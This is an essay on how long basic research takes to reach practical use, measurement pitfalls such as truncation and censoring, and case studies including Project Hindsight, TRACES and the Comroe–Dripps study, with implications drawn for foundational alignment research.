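# How long basic research takes to reach practical use, and what this suggests for alignment research

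## What a research lag is and how it is measured

A research lag is the number of years between a stated starting point in research, such as the first publication of an idea, and a stated point of use, such as the first product that relies on it. Since the 1960s, economists, physicians and government agencies have tried to measure these lags, above all for basic research, which aims to increase understanding (studies define the term differently). They do so partly because research that takes longer to reach use brings a lower return on the money spent. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites an estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research bring a return of 13% a year if findings take 10 years to reach patients, and 6% if they take 25.

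The same question now arises for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much AI safety research deals with systems that already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, includes among its priorities filtering dangerous material out of training data and attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Foundational alignment research aims at general theory or understanding, with no immediate use in a particular system.

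Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out an early agenda for alignment research in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They compared the theory they wanted to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, so the account was not a usable chess program, but it supplied the concepts that explain why a practical program should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away and argued for starting at once. They also granted that theory comes before application in some fields and after it in others. The obvious way to estimate when research begun in the 2010s might be used is to look at the history of other research, but the figures in that literature mean little until one knows what each study counted.

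### Choosing the two dates

Researchers have a good deal of freedom in choosing where a lag starts and ends. They commonly start it at the first idea, the grant proposal, the first publication or the patent, and end it at the first working device, regulatory approval, the first sale, an official recommendation or widespread use. Some events can be either. For example, publication is the end point in a study of how fast trials report their results, but the starting point in a study of how fast doctors act on those results.

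In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) cut a list of nearly 200 such events to 11 that usually have a clear date in accessible records. These run from the submission of a research proposal to the moment a treatment becomes standard practice. They still concluded that the choice of starting point is to some extent arbitrary and has a major effect on the total lag.

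Their case studies support this. For olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia, they count 28 years from the early research to a recommendation by NICE, the body that issues treatment guidelines in England. They count 20 years from "discovery", which for a medicine they define as the first synthesis of the compound with the disease in mind. The choice of end point can matter more. Britain banned tobacco advertising on television 26 years after the first evidence that smoking causes illness, and banned it widely after 54 years. Either figure is a correct measure of how long the finding took to affect policy.

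Published figures for drugs differ in the same way. In the table that Morris and colleagues compiled from 23 papers, one study of American drugs gives 8.2 years from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval, another gives 11.5 years from chemical synthesis to approval, and a third gives 28 years from the enabling scientific research to the market, with a range of 11 to 67 years for individual drugs. The studies covered different sets of drugs, so definitions don't explain all of the difference, but most of the pattern is what one would expect from measuring from an earlier start.

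Adding up the durations of a lag's stages overstates the full lag when the stages overlap. In the history of screening for abdominal aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery), one study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the large trial that followed it started in 1989. Hanney and colleagues therefore counted five years for that stage rather than seven. They also proposed keeping the word "lag" for avoidable delay and calling the whole interval "time elapsed", since some of the time is spent on necessary testing. Most of the literature still uses "lag" for the whole interval.

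### The example of blood pressure

The physiologist Julius Comroe, who spent years studying how medical advances came about, told the history of the blood pressure cuff in *A Page in the story of hypertension* (1978). In the 1720s the English clergyman Stephen Hales tied a brass tube into a horse's artery, connected it to a long upright glass tube with a flexible goose windpipe, and saw the blood rise more than eight feet. Hales wanted to know what makes sap rise in trees and had no particular interest in medicine. He published his account in 1733, and little followed for about a century.

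In 1828 a French medical student, Poiseuille, replaced the nine-foot tube with a U-shaped tube of mercury. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the column could be 13.6 times shorter. Poiseuille wanted to find out where in the circulation the blood meets resistance, and was not looking for a clinical tool either. In 1896 Riva-Rocci, in Turin, built an arm cuff that gave accurate and repeatable readings of peak pressure in people, and in 1905 Korotkoff showed how to read the lower pressure between beats as well. The American physician Theodore Janeway measured the blood pressure of 7,872 patients between 1903 and 1912 and found a peak pressure of 165 or more in 11.1% of them. In 1913 he described high blood pressure as a common and serious disease. Cecil's medical textbook did not give it its own section until 1930.

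Comroe put the lag between measuring blood pressure in a horse and measuring it in a human at 172 years, and elsewhere in the same lecture at about 175. He ended the lag with Riva-Rocci's method. But according to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Faivre took the first accurate reading in a person in 1856, by connecting a patient's artery directly to a mercury manometer. Glenny (1904), in *Accurate Determination of Blood Pressure as an Aid to Diagnosis*, dated the first recorded human pressure to Vierordt in 1855, but called Vierordt's methods inaccurate. Comroe's end point is therefore the first method that an ordinary doctor could use on an ordinary patient. That is a sensible choice, but it makes the lag 40 years longer than if it ended with Faivre's reading.

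The years between the possible starts and ends are as follows.

| Start | First accurate human reading (1856) | Arm cuff (1896) | Janeway's study in print (1913) | Textbook section (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hales's account (1733) | 123 | 163 | 180 | 197 |
| Poiseuille's manometer (1828) | 28 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| Riva-Rocci's cuff (1896) | – | – | 17 | 34 |

The same history yields lags from 17 to 197 years. The right row depends on what one counts as the research behind the cuff, and the historical record doesn't establish what should count.

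None of these can be taken as a typical lag, because Comroe picked a striking case and was arguing for a policy of finding gifted scientists, funding them and leaving them alone. His account also shows that instruments explain only part of the delay. Some of it was the time it took for people to want the result. Leading 19th-century pathologists taught that high blood pressure was the heart's useful response to diseased kidneys, so doctors had little reason to measure it and a reason not to lower it.

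### Tracing backward and following forward

Comroe got to Hales by backward tracing, starting from a successful application and searching for the research it depended on. The US Department of Defense had used the same approach in Project Hindsight, which Comroe and Dripps (1974) describe as a retrospective analysis of 20 weapons. The method's advantages are that every case has an end date, the participants have often left records, and the researcher can ask what the application needed.

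Backward tracing cannot measure how often research gets used. Suppose that scientists make 100 discoveries in some year, that ten of them eventually find a use, and that half of those ten do so within 20 years. A researcher who starts from the ten applications will correctly report a median lag of 20 years, but the calculation leaves out the other 90 discoveries because they led to no application. A discovery picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being used within 20 years.

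This can be written as a product. Let *p* be the share of discoveries that anyone ever uses, and let *F(t)* be the share of the used ones whose lag is at most *t* years. Then

P(in use within *t* years) = *p* × *F(t)*.

Backward tracing can give only a shaky estimate of *F(t)*, because a tracer who stops at Poiseuille gets a much shorter lag than one who goes back to Hales. It can't estimate *p*, which matters at least as much for foundational alignment research, most of which has yet to prove useful or useless.

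To estimate both how many discoveries find a use and how long they take, researchers need a forward cohort, a set of discoveries chosen when they were new and then followed. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles published in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly stated that the work promised a new treatment or means of prevention. The study then looked for randomized trials and licensed clinical use. The purpose of this design is to keep the articles that led to neither in the count.

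Forward cohorts have their own bias. A cohort of papers chosen because they looked "highly promising" at the start will probably overstate *p* for basic research in general, and it will miss research whose use nobody foresaw. For example, a panel choosing medically promising work in 1733 would have had little reason to pick a clergyman's measurements on horses. The method is also slow, because decades must pass before a cohort can reveal long lags.

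### Truncation and censoring

A study that looks only a fixed number of years back or forward will miss any lag longer than that. This is called truncation, and it can greatly lower the average lag the study finds. Suppose 40 discoveries have lags of 1 year, 2 years, and so on up to 40. Their average lag is 20.5 years. If a researcher counts only lags of up to 15 years, perhaps because the database goes back no further, 15 of the 40 discoveries remain, and their average lag is 8 years.

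The 8 in this example comes entirely from the cutoff. If the true lags had run evenly from 1 to 400 years, a 15-year window would still have produced an average of 8, but from a smaller fraction of the cases. For an even spread, a window of *T* years gives an average of (*T* + 1)/2. Real lags are not spread evenly, so this formula will be less exact for them, but their average still cannot exceed the window. Morris and colleagues suspect that a similar effect lies behind the often repeated figure of 17 years for medical research, because citation indexes, other records and people's memories cover a limited period, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure.

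Young fields always have this problem. By the end of 2026, alignment theory from 2014 cannot have shown a lag of more than 12 years. If lags in the field were spread evenly, as in the example, 30% of the work from 2014 would have found a use by then, after an average of 6.5 years. Someone who looked only at those successes would greatly underestimate the field's typical lag.

Censoring is a milder problem, because the researcher at least knows that the unfinished cases exist. A case is censored if its lag is still running when the study ends, so the researcher knows only the lag's minimum length. Suppose the researcher in the example has a list of all 40 discoveries, all made in the same year, and checks on them 15 years later. Fifteen are in use, and the other 25 have lags of more than 15 years. Leaving out those 25 gives the same misleading average of 8 years as before. Counting each of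 them as 15 years raises the average to about 12.4, which is still far too low.

Survival analysis is the standard statistical method for including discoveries that have not yet been used. Statisticians developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. For each year after discovery, they take the cases still unused at the start of the year and calculate the fraction that stayed unused through it. Multiplying the fractions up to a given year gives the share still unused at the end of that year. A discovery that is still unused after eight years counts toward the first eight fractions but not later ones.

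If an outcome has not happened yet, no technique can determine whether it will happen later or never. One study in the table by Morris and colleagues followed research projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981. It checked in 1992 whether they had led to a publication. The range given is 3.9 to 5.7 years for projects with positive results, and 6.9 years to infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results.

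### Why the average is a poor summary

Censoring is one reason to prefer the median lag, which half the cases fall below, to the mean. In the example of 40 discoveries, the researcher can calculate the median after 21 years, once just over half of them are in use. The researcher can't calculate the mean until the last discovery comes into use in year 40, and can never calculate it over all the cases if even one discovery never finds a use.

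The mean also gives great weight to a few extreme cases. For example, ten hypothetical lags of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 172 years, the last being Comroe's figure for blood pressure, have a mean of 25.4 years and a median of 9.5. The mean is longer than nine of the ten lags. The median, the range of the middle half (roughly 7 to 12 years) and the 172-year outlier would together give a reader most of the information.

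For alignment, someone who expects advanced AI in ten years needs to know what share of research reaches use in less than ten. A median gives only part of the answer. The rest requires the lag distribution, meaning the full spread of lags across many cases. Two fields can share a median of 20 years while one delivers almost none of its eventual uses in the first decade and the other delivers a third. Morris and colleagues found that studies of medical lags seldom report even a range. In one study of highly cited medical interventions, the middle half of the lags between first description and first specific use ran from 0 to 221 years.

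## Tracing weapons and inventions back to their origins: Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies traced modern technology back to the research behind it and came to nearly opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense studied weapons and found that recent basic research had contributed very little to them directly. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, studied five inventions and found basic research at the origin of every one. The usual explanation, which accounts for only part of the difference, is that the Defense Department's teams looked back about 20 years and the Foundation's looked further.

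### Why the Pentagon wanted the study

The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on scientific and technical research between 1945 and 1963, and by the mid-1960s it had to defend the spending. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed Project Hindsight, listed the objections in its final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Some critics thought NASA and the National Science Foundation could supply much of the science the military needed. Others thought laboratories were producing results faster than anyone could use them, or that research spending was close to the point where more money would buy little.

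In July 1965 Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered Project Hindsight to find out which management practices made research likely to be used, and how much weapons had improved through research, relative to its cost. Neither aim required careful measurement of the lag between research and use, and the lag figures people now quote from the study are a by-product.

### From a weapon back to an idea

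Isenson's teams examined 20 systems: seven missiles, two torpedoes, two sea mines, two nuclear warheads, a howitzer, a tank shell, an artillery computer, a radar, a night-vision scope, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they picked systems with a comparable predecessor to identify what the new one added.

The investigators were experienced scientists and engineers, mostly from the Defense Department. Pilot studies had shown that the results depended heavily on who did the investigating. "A young scientist or engineer, no matter how brilliant, generally lacks background," Isenson wrote. A team began with the technical documents and the engineers who had developed the system, and looked for parts or techniques that rested on new knowledge. It then asked the user of each one where the idea had come from. The team went to that source, whether a report or a person,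 and repeated the process until it reached whoever had first had the idea.

The teams counted what they called "research or exploratory development events". An event was a fairly short period of work in which somebody conceived a new idea and first showed that it was feasible. It did not include building a prototype afterward. An idea counted as new if the inventor's colleagues and supervisors thought it was new at the time, even if it strictly wasn't.

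An example from the navigation satellite shows how much work counted as one event. Researchers calculated and demonstrated that they could work out a satellite's orbit from a single pass overhead by accurately measuring how the frequency of its radio signal shifts as it approaches and recedes. Planners seem to have first seriously considered a navigation satellite in late 1957 or early 1958. The first fully operational one went into orbit about six years later, on December 6, 1963.

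For most systems, the teams found 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945. They had about three months per system, so they could study only some of these in detail. They estimated that they covered about 20% of the contributions to the C-141 transport aircraft, 75% of those to the Lance missile and over 95% of those to the mines. They ended with 710 events, and Isenson estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

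Such a partial search could easily have produced arbitrary results, so Isenson had two teams study the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's. The two lists gave much the same breakdown by cost, source of funds and type of laboratory. This is good evidence that another team following the same rules would have reached similar totals, but it doesn't show whether the rules were sensible.

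### What the 710 events were

The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9%, or about 64 events, as science. They also divided research into directed and undirected, based on what had prompted it. Directed research started from a stated problem, and its results were reported to whoever had the problem. Undirected research, in practice, meant work that did not clearly belong to a larger program run by an agency with a practical mission. Most of it was done in small university projects with one or two investigators.

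Nearly all the science was directed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that in 98% of the science events, the scientist seems to have been motivated mainly by a practical problem. In a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the Pentagon official who had overseen the project, attributed two of the 710 total events (0.3%) to undirected science.

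Recent science gave engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something in only two cases: the transistor and related devices, and the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a technique that engineers were already using with partial success. For example, radar operators had trouble extracting information from their signals. This led to research on the theory of filters, and that research led to better radars. Similarly, noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter propellers.

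The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that officials at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office had seen a draft of these results before publication and raised concerns. The draft described the contribution of recent undirected science as very small. In the released version, that sentence instead said that recent science had contributed most when the effort was oriented.

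### Nine years, or 20 and more

For directed basic research, Isenson reported a median lag of nine years between the scientific event and the use of the new knowledge in designing a weapon. He gave no median for undirected basic research, saying only that the transfer can take 20 years or more. The collection included only about two undirected events, too few for a much more exact estimate.

The nine years end at the design stage, so the lag to use was longer. The Air Force ordered development of the C-141 in April 1961 and first flew it in service in October 1964. The Bullpup missile took about four years to go from the start of development to its first production run, and the Hound Dog missile took about three years to develop. Adding three or four years for development gives a lag of roughly 12 or 13 years from a scientific event to a weapon in production or service.

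The cutoff date also limits what we can conclude from the nine-year figure. The teams generally traced technology back to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. The length of the window therefore depended on when each system was developed.

| System | Start of development | Longest lag allowed for technology (from about 1945) | Longest lag allowed for science (from 1935) |
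|---|---|---|---|
| Bullpup missile | 1954 | 9 years | 19 years |
| Hound Dog missile | 1956 | 11 years | 21 years |
| C-141 aircraft | 1961 | 16 years | 26 years |

Hindsight's 20-year search limit could by itself produce a median lag close to the nine years Isenson reported. If lags are evenly spread, those found by a 20-year search have a median of about ten years, however long the true lags run. There could therefore have been many much longer lags that the teams had no way to find.

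The nine-year figure also reflects a particular kind of research. Isenson described much of the useful science as mopping up after engineers who had a working technology but did not fully understand it. The scientists knew who wanted the answer, and the engineers were ready to use it. Foundational alignment research of the 2010s also had a stated problem, but no engineers yet had the smarter-than-human system the theory was meant for. Nine years is therefore a doubtful guide even for alignment research that the researchers themselves would call directed.

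Of the 710 events, 67% took place before the design of the system in which the team found them. The rest came afterward, in response to problems that engineers had run into. For the Lance missile, 41% of events came after engineering development had started, and for the Minuteman II missile, 60% did. These events have negative lags when measured to the start of development. The engineers had extrapolated from experience and had been too optimistic about what they already knew how to do. The developers of the sea mines had worked through a prototype stage first, and the events for the mines were spread more evenly over time, with no surge after development started.

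Waiting for money seems to have caused very little of the lag. The median delay between having an idea and starting work on it was a few days, though a few very long delays raised the average to three to four weeks. But the sample includes only ideas that were eventually used, so it excludes any that were abandoned after years of waiting for a grant.

### The science that Hindsight left out

Isenson wrote that nobody could validly use Hindsight to draw conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important discoveries came before the period he had studied. He thought undirected research had been immensely valuable on a scale of 50 years or more. None of the scientific events would have been possible without one or more of the great theories, such as classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. If the teams had counted each use of Newton's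 laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

His own data support the point. The teams traced less than 16% of the technology events (at most about 103) to science done after 1935. The rest applied 19th-century theories, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Even with the 64 science events included, fewer than a quarter of the 710 events depended on science from the previous 30 years or so. Some of the others depended on much older science, with lags that Hindsight never measured.

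Isenson thought that much of this older science reached weapons through education, which he treated as a separate payoff. Engineers learned the theories as students and used them for the rest of their careers. He found that, on average, they did their most productive work about 10 to 15 years after graduating. If a discovery takes some years to enter the curriculum, and the students who learn it take another 10 to 15 to reach their peak, this route would often take more than 20 years. Handbooks were another route, and many of the most used were at least 15 years old.

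He also offered evidence that research money improved teaching. The 23 universities that did most of the Pentagon's academic research awarded 25% of American doctorates but trained 50% of the people with doctorates who contributed to the events. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those universities probably attracted stronger students, and students trained on military problems were more likely to work on them later.

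The study also had no comparison group of unused research. Isenson considered failures too hard to define. For example, the Air Force's Navaho missile never entered service, but the teams traced guidance systems, onboard computers and rocket engines in later weapons back to work done for it.

### The National Science Foundation's reply

Hindsight threatened the case for funding science without a practical goal. Critics complained to *Science* that the period studied was too short, and the National Science Foundation paid the IIT Research Institute in Chicago to do another tracing study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

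The researchers chose five innovations: magnetic ferrites, which are ceramic magnetic materials used in electronics; the video tape recorder; the contraceptive pill; the electron microscope; and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. They charted the main events that led to each one and sorted the events into non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge; mission-oriented research, done with an application in view; and development. They found that all five innovations originated in non-mission research.

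TRACES is usually quoted as finding that about 70% of the key events were non-mission research, 20% mission-oriented research and 10% development. The non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of them happened more than ten years before it. Innovations took an average of nine years to go from conception to demonstration.

The nine-year figures from Hindsight and TRACES measure different intervals. The Hindsight figure runs from a piece of directed science to its use by a designer. The TRACES figure runs from the conception of an invention, when most of the basic research is already complete, to its demonstration. If an innovation was conceived nine years before its demonstration and rested on research done 20 to 30 years before the demonstration, that research would have existed for 11 to 21 years before anyone thought of the invention.

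### The pill as an example

The contraceptive pill fits this pattern well. In 1921 the Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt reported that he had made female animals temporarily infertile by transplanting ovaries from pregnant animals into them. Chemists isolated the hormone progesterone in 1934, and in 1937 Makepeace and colleagues showed that injecting it stops rabbits from ovulating. Progesterone was scarce and expensive until the early 1940s, when the chemist Russell Marker worked out how to make it from plants.

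In 1951 chemists at Syntex, a company in Mexico City, made a synthetic version of progesterone that works when swallowed. The same year the biologist Gregory Pincus began looking for a hormonal contraceptive. Large trials started in Puerto Rico in 1956. American regulators approved the first pill in 1957 for menstrual disorders and in 1960 for contraception.

The lag to the pill in 1960 is 39 years from Haberlandt's work, 23 from the rabbit experiments and 9 from the work of 1951. A team that looked back only 20 years would have started in 1940 and found Marker's manufacturing process, the synthetic hormones and the trials. It would have missed the isolation of progesterone and the discovery that it blocks ovulation, and would have concluded that the pill came almost entirely from research with a practical purpose.

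The case also shows how uncertain the classification can be. Haberlandt was openly interested in contraception, though a researcher might well assume that his work, the oldest on the list, was pure physiology. Whether his experiment counts as non-mission research depends on whether one goes by his intentions, the setting he worked in, or how far he was from a product.

### The Battelle follow-up

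The National Science Foundation then commissioned a larger set of histories from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization, which reported in 1973. Three of its cases came from TRACES. Battelle measured each lag from the first conception of the innovation to its first realization, when a product or method was ready for use.

| Innovation | First conception | First realization | Lag in years |
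|---|---|---|---|
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Contraceptive pill | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| High-yield wheat of the Green Revolution | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Photocopying (electrophotography) | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Input-output analysis in economics | 1936 | 1964 | 28 |
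| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |

The mean lag is 19.2 years and the median is 20.5. These lags exclude any basic research done before the first conception, as the entry for the pill shows, so lags measured from basic research would be longer. Ten famous successes are not a representative sample, but the range of 6 to 32 years is still useful because the researchers applied one definition to all ten. Different starting points can't explain the range, except where the researchers disagreed about what counts as a first conception.

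Input-output analysis, a method for calculating how much each industry buys from the others, is the closest of the ten to a theory. It took 28 years, longer than any of the others except the pacemaker. One case proves little, but it suggests that an idea can be slow to reach use even when nobody has to manufacture it.

### Does the length of the window explain the disagreement?

If the window fully explained the difference, cutting off the TRACES data at the same point should roughly reproduce Hindsight's result. The quoted figures allow a rough test. Out of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research. About 90% of those 70 came more than ten years before the innovation, which leaves about seven in the last ten years. If all 30 other events also fell in those ten years, non-mission research would make up 7 of the remaining 37 events, or about 19%.

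That is the lowest share the figures allow. A 20-year window would include more non-mission events and raise the share. Hindsight's teams looked back very roughly 20 years for science, and found that undirected research made up 0.3% of events and science of any kind only 9%. The window therefore explains a large part of the fall from 70%, but not all of it.

One possible reason the two studies reached different results is that they chose different kinds of cases. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with an earlier weapon of the same kind, which favors finding many small improvements. The new howitzer, for example, was lighter and had about 40% more range than the old one because of five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminum. Isenson thought that a study of the first atomic bomb would instead trace most of it to a few discoveries by physicists such as Einstein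 and Fermi. TRACES, by contrast, studied new inventions. Two of its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, were tools for scientists, so it is not surprising that they came out of science.

The two teams also sorted research differently. Hindsight counted work as directed if it belonged to an organized program aimed at a recognized problem, even a general one. TRACES sorted research more by whether the research itself aimed at knowledge or at an application. If a physicist studied semiconductors out of curiosity in a laboratory that a military agency paid to improve electronics, Hindsight could count the work as directed and TRACES could count it as non-mission.

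Hindsight's percentages also depend on how finely one divides the work into events, because Isenson gave all events in a system equal weight. His reason, a fair one as far as it goes, was that each event was necessary. He pointed out that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still huge and leaky. But if a weapon needs one scientific discovery and ten engineering steps to exploit it, science accounts for 1 event in 11, or 9%, which is also Hindsight's figure. Science's share would be 9% even if the weapon were impossible without the discovery.

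A serious argument for Hindsight's shorter window is that the number of events drops steeply toward its early edge. If the cutoff had hidden a lot of older work, one might expect the count to still be high, or rising, at the point where the teams stopped looking.

The drop has other possible causes. The Defense Department's research spending rose from about $115 million in 1945 to $1.5 billion in 1963. If a dollar was equally likely to produce something useful in either year, 1963 would have yielded about 13 times as many events. Older events are also harder to trace, because people retire, forget and throw away files. And since 91% of the events were technology, a steep drop in the total mostly reflects how recent the engineering was. There could still be a separate group of older scientific discoveries like the ones in TRACES.

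A longer window also has a weakness. The 50 years before 1965 include the development of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, on which much of modern electronics depends, and few periods in the history of science have been as useful to engineers. The TRACES result could therefore be right for the inventions of the 1950s but a poor guide to how much basic research in later decades contributed to later technology.

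### Later criticism and a second Hindsight

In 1979 the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg also criticized Hindsight, in a review of studies that had credited innovation mainly to demand. They objected that such studies used "need" so loosely that almost any innovation could count as a response to one. Hindsight is open to this objection. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that 61% of the events were aimed at the needs of a particular weapon system and another 27% at needs shared by a class of systems, but a military laboratory can describe nearly anything it does as meeting a military need, especially after the work has succeeded.

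This matters for the lags as well as the shares, because the contrast between nine years for directed research and 20 or more for undirected research depends on telling the two apart. If interviewers in the 1960s tended to attach a purpose to work that had since proved useful, some research that began without a purpose was counted as directed. Directed research may also have had shorter lags partly because research already close to an application is more likely to have a sponsor with a problem to solve.

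Between 2004 and 2006, Richard Chait, John Lyons and Duncan Long of the National Defense University revived the approach as Project Hindsight Revisited. They traced "critical technology events" in the development of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They were mainly interested in how Army laboratories and contractors had worked together, so the studies are more useful as histories of engineering than as measurements of research lags.

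## Tracing medical advances: the Comroe–Dripps study and its failed replication

Comroe and the anesthesiologist Robert Dripps made the best-known attempt to measure how much basic research contributes to medicine. In 1976 they reported in *Science* that 62% of the key research behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine was basic. In 2003 three British researchers reported that they had tried and failed to repeat the study. They then used a different method in a different field of medicine and put the share at between 2% and 21%. Both projects also estimated research lags, and the reasons their shares disagree affect those lags too.

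Comroe and Dripps were responding to Project Hindsight, which had impressed Congress. They explained in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) that other scientists had already answered Hindsight with case histories, but had picked the cases themselves. Comroe and Dripps wanted a method that didn't depend on their own choice of examples. They also admitted to a "strong personal conviction" about how medical advances happen.

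### From ten advances to 529 articles

Comroe and Dripps began by asking about 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. They chose physicians, who see the benefit to patients, so that the list would not tilt toward basic science. Another 40 to 50 specialists in each field then voted on the list. Nearly every voter ranked open heart surgery first. The rest of the top ten were blood vessel surgery, drugs for high blood pressure, treatment of coronary disease, resuscitation, diuretic pills, intensive care, antibiotics, new diagnostic methods and the prevention of polio, which can paralyze the muscles used in breathing.

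For each advance, Comroe and Dripps worked with consultants to list the "bodies of knowledge" that had to exist first. In 1974 they listed 25 for open heart surgery and about 150 for all ten advances. By 1976 the total was 137. They then arranged the important scientific articles on each body of knowledge in chronological tables and selected the key ones. An article was key if it changed the direction of later research in a way that proved important for one of the ten advances, reported something essential to an advance, or described an advance's final step.

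The study counted an article as key only if it had already contributed to at least one of the ten advances. Like all backward tracing, it therefore cannot show what share of basic research ever finds a use.

The *Science* paper gives the number of key articles as 529, but Comroe gave it as 663 in his 1978 lecture. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), the report on the attempted replication, traces the difference to a longer version of the study that the US government published in 1977.

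| | 1976 paper | 1977 report |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 144 | 166 |
| Articles examined | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Articles given special consideration | 2,500 | 3,400 |
| Key articles | 529 | 663 |

They assumed that Comroe had kept working and added late replies. The extra articles made almost no difference to the results. The share of articles that were not clinically oriented was 41.0% in the paper and 40.5% in the lecture.

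### The knowledge behind open heart surgery

Surgeons cannot operate inside a beating heart for long, so they need a machine to pump the patient's blood and add oxygen to it. The surgeon John Gibbon started work on one in 1934. Comroe and Dripps asked what he had to know before he could consider building one.

One requirement was a way to keep blood from clotting in the machine. While waiting for a place at medical school, Jay McLean had asked the physiologist William Howell for a year in his laboratory to see if he could solve a problem by himself. Howell set him to work on a substance from the brain that makes blood clot. McLean instead found heparin, which stops clotting, in liver. In 1933 two researchers in Toronto set out to purify it because physiologists needed it for experiments. Pure, potent heparin became available in 1934, and Comroe and Dripps thought it was no coincidence that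 Gibbon began his work that year.

The machine also needed large amounts of safe donor blood. Karl Landsteiner had discovered blood groups while studying basic problems in immunology, and other scientists had worked out how long red blood cells live and how to store them. The pump's tubes and valves needed plastics, which chemists had been developing since 1905. The operation also required X-rays, the electrocardiogram, anesthesia, antibiotics and a way to stop and restart the heart.

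One of Gibbon's patients had died of a blood clot in the lung, and he wanted a machine that would bypass the lung while he removed such a clot. His work counts as directed research by any definition, but he did not have its most important use, heart surgery, in mind. He first operated successfully on a patient's heart with the machine in 1953, 19 years after he began work on it and about 37 years after McLean found heparin.

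### What 41% and 62% measure

Comroe and Dripps classified the key articles in two ways, and people often confuse the results. The first was by whether an article was clinically oriented, meaning that the author mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease. A mention did not count if it was only speculation at the end. Experiments on animals or cells could qualify. By this test, 217 of the 529 articles (41%) were not clinically oriented.

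Comroe and Dripps then asked whether the research was basic, meaning that the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as observe and measure it. The investigator's motive didn't matter, so a doctor who studied how a drug lowers blood pressure, in order to treat patients better, was doing basic research. They classed 62% of the entries as basic, made up of 37% that had no clinical orientation and 25% that had one.

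The Pentagon's claim was about undirected research, so the 62% doesn't contradict it. The 37% and the 41% are closer comparisons, and both are still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

The 62% is also a share of entries rather than articles. Some articles fit more than one category, so the 529 articles produced 567 entries, of which 350 were basic. The definitions should prevent an article from appearing under both basic headings. If none did, 66% of the articles were basic, which agrees with Comroe's later statement that almost two thirds of the 663 articles dealt with basic mechanisms.

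The shares vary widely between advances. These figures come from the 1976 tables, which have no separate row for intensive care.

| Advance | Key articles | Not clinically oriented | Basic research (share of entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 88 | 40% | 63% |
| Blood vessel surgery | 48 | 17% | 30% |
| Drugs for high blood pressure | 79 | 56% | 72% |
| Treatment of coronary disease | 65 | 32% | 60% |
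| Resuscitation | 40 | 40% | 64% |
| Diuretic pills | 43 | 56% | 84% |
| Antibiotics | 53 | 25% | 56% |
| New diagnostic methods | 94 | 56% | 60% |
| Prevention of polio | 19 | 16% | 79% |
| All | 529 | 41% | 62% |

The two measures can differ widely, as they did for polio, where nearly all the key articles mentioned the disease and most also investigated mechanisms. Drugs relied on basic research much more than blood vessel surgery did, so choosing a different ten advances could easily have produced an overall figure of 50% or 75%.

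### Comroe's lags

Comroe separately tabulated the lags between discovery and clinical use for a presidential panel on biomedical research that reported in 1976. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, summarized his results that year in *Development and Diffusion of Medical Technology*, along with a similar tabulation by Battelle. Together the two tabulations covered 186 innovations, and in each tabulation the median lag from "conception" to availability was ten years or less.

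The summary gives no other points in the distribution, so we can't tell how long the slower half of these innovations took. All 186 innovations also eventually worked. The median is much shorter than the 20.5 years Battelle reported in 1973 for ten famous cases, which suggests that famous cases may be unusually slow.

The individual examples that Comroe and Dripps gave in 1974 range from a few months to several centuries.

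| Discovery | First shown | Clinical use, by their account | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1895 | 1896 | less than 1 |
| Techniques for repairing and joining blood vessels | 1902–1910 | 1940 | 30–38 |
| Restarting a heart with an electric shock | 1899 | 1956 | 57 |
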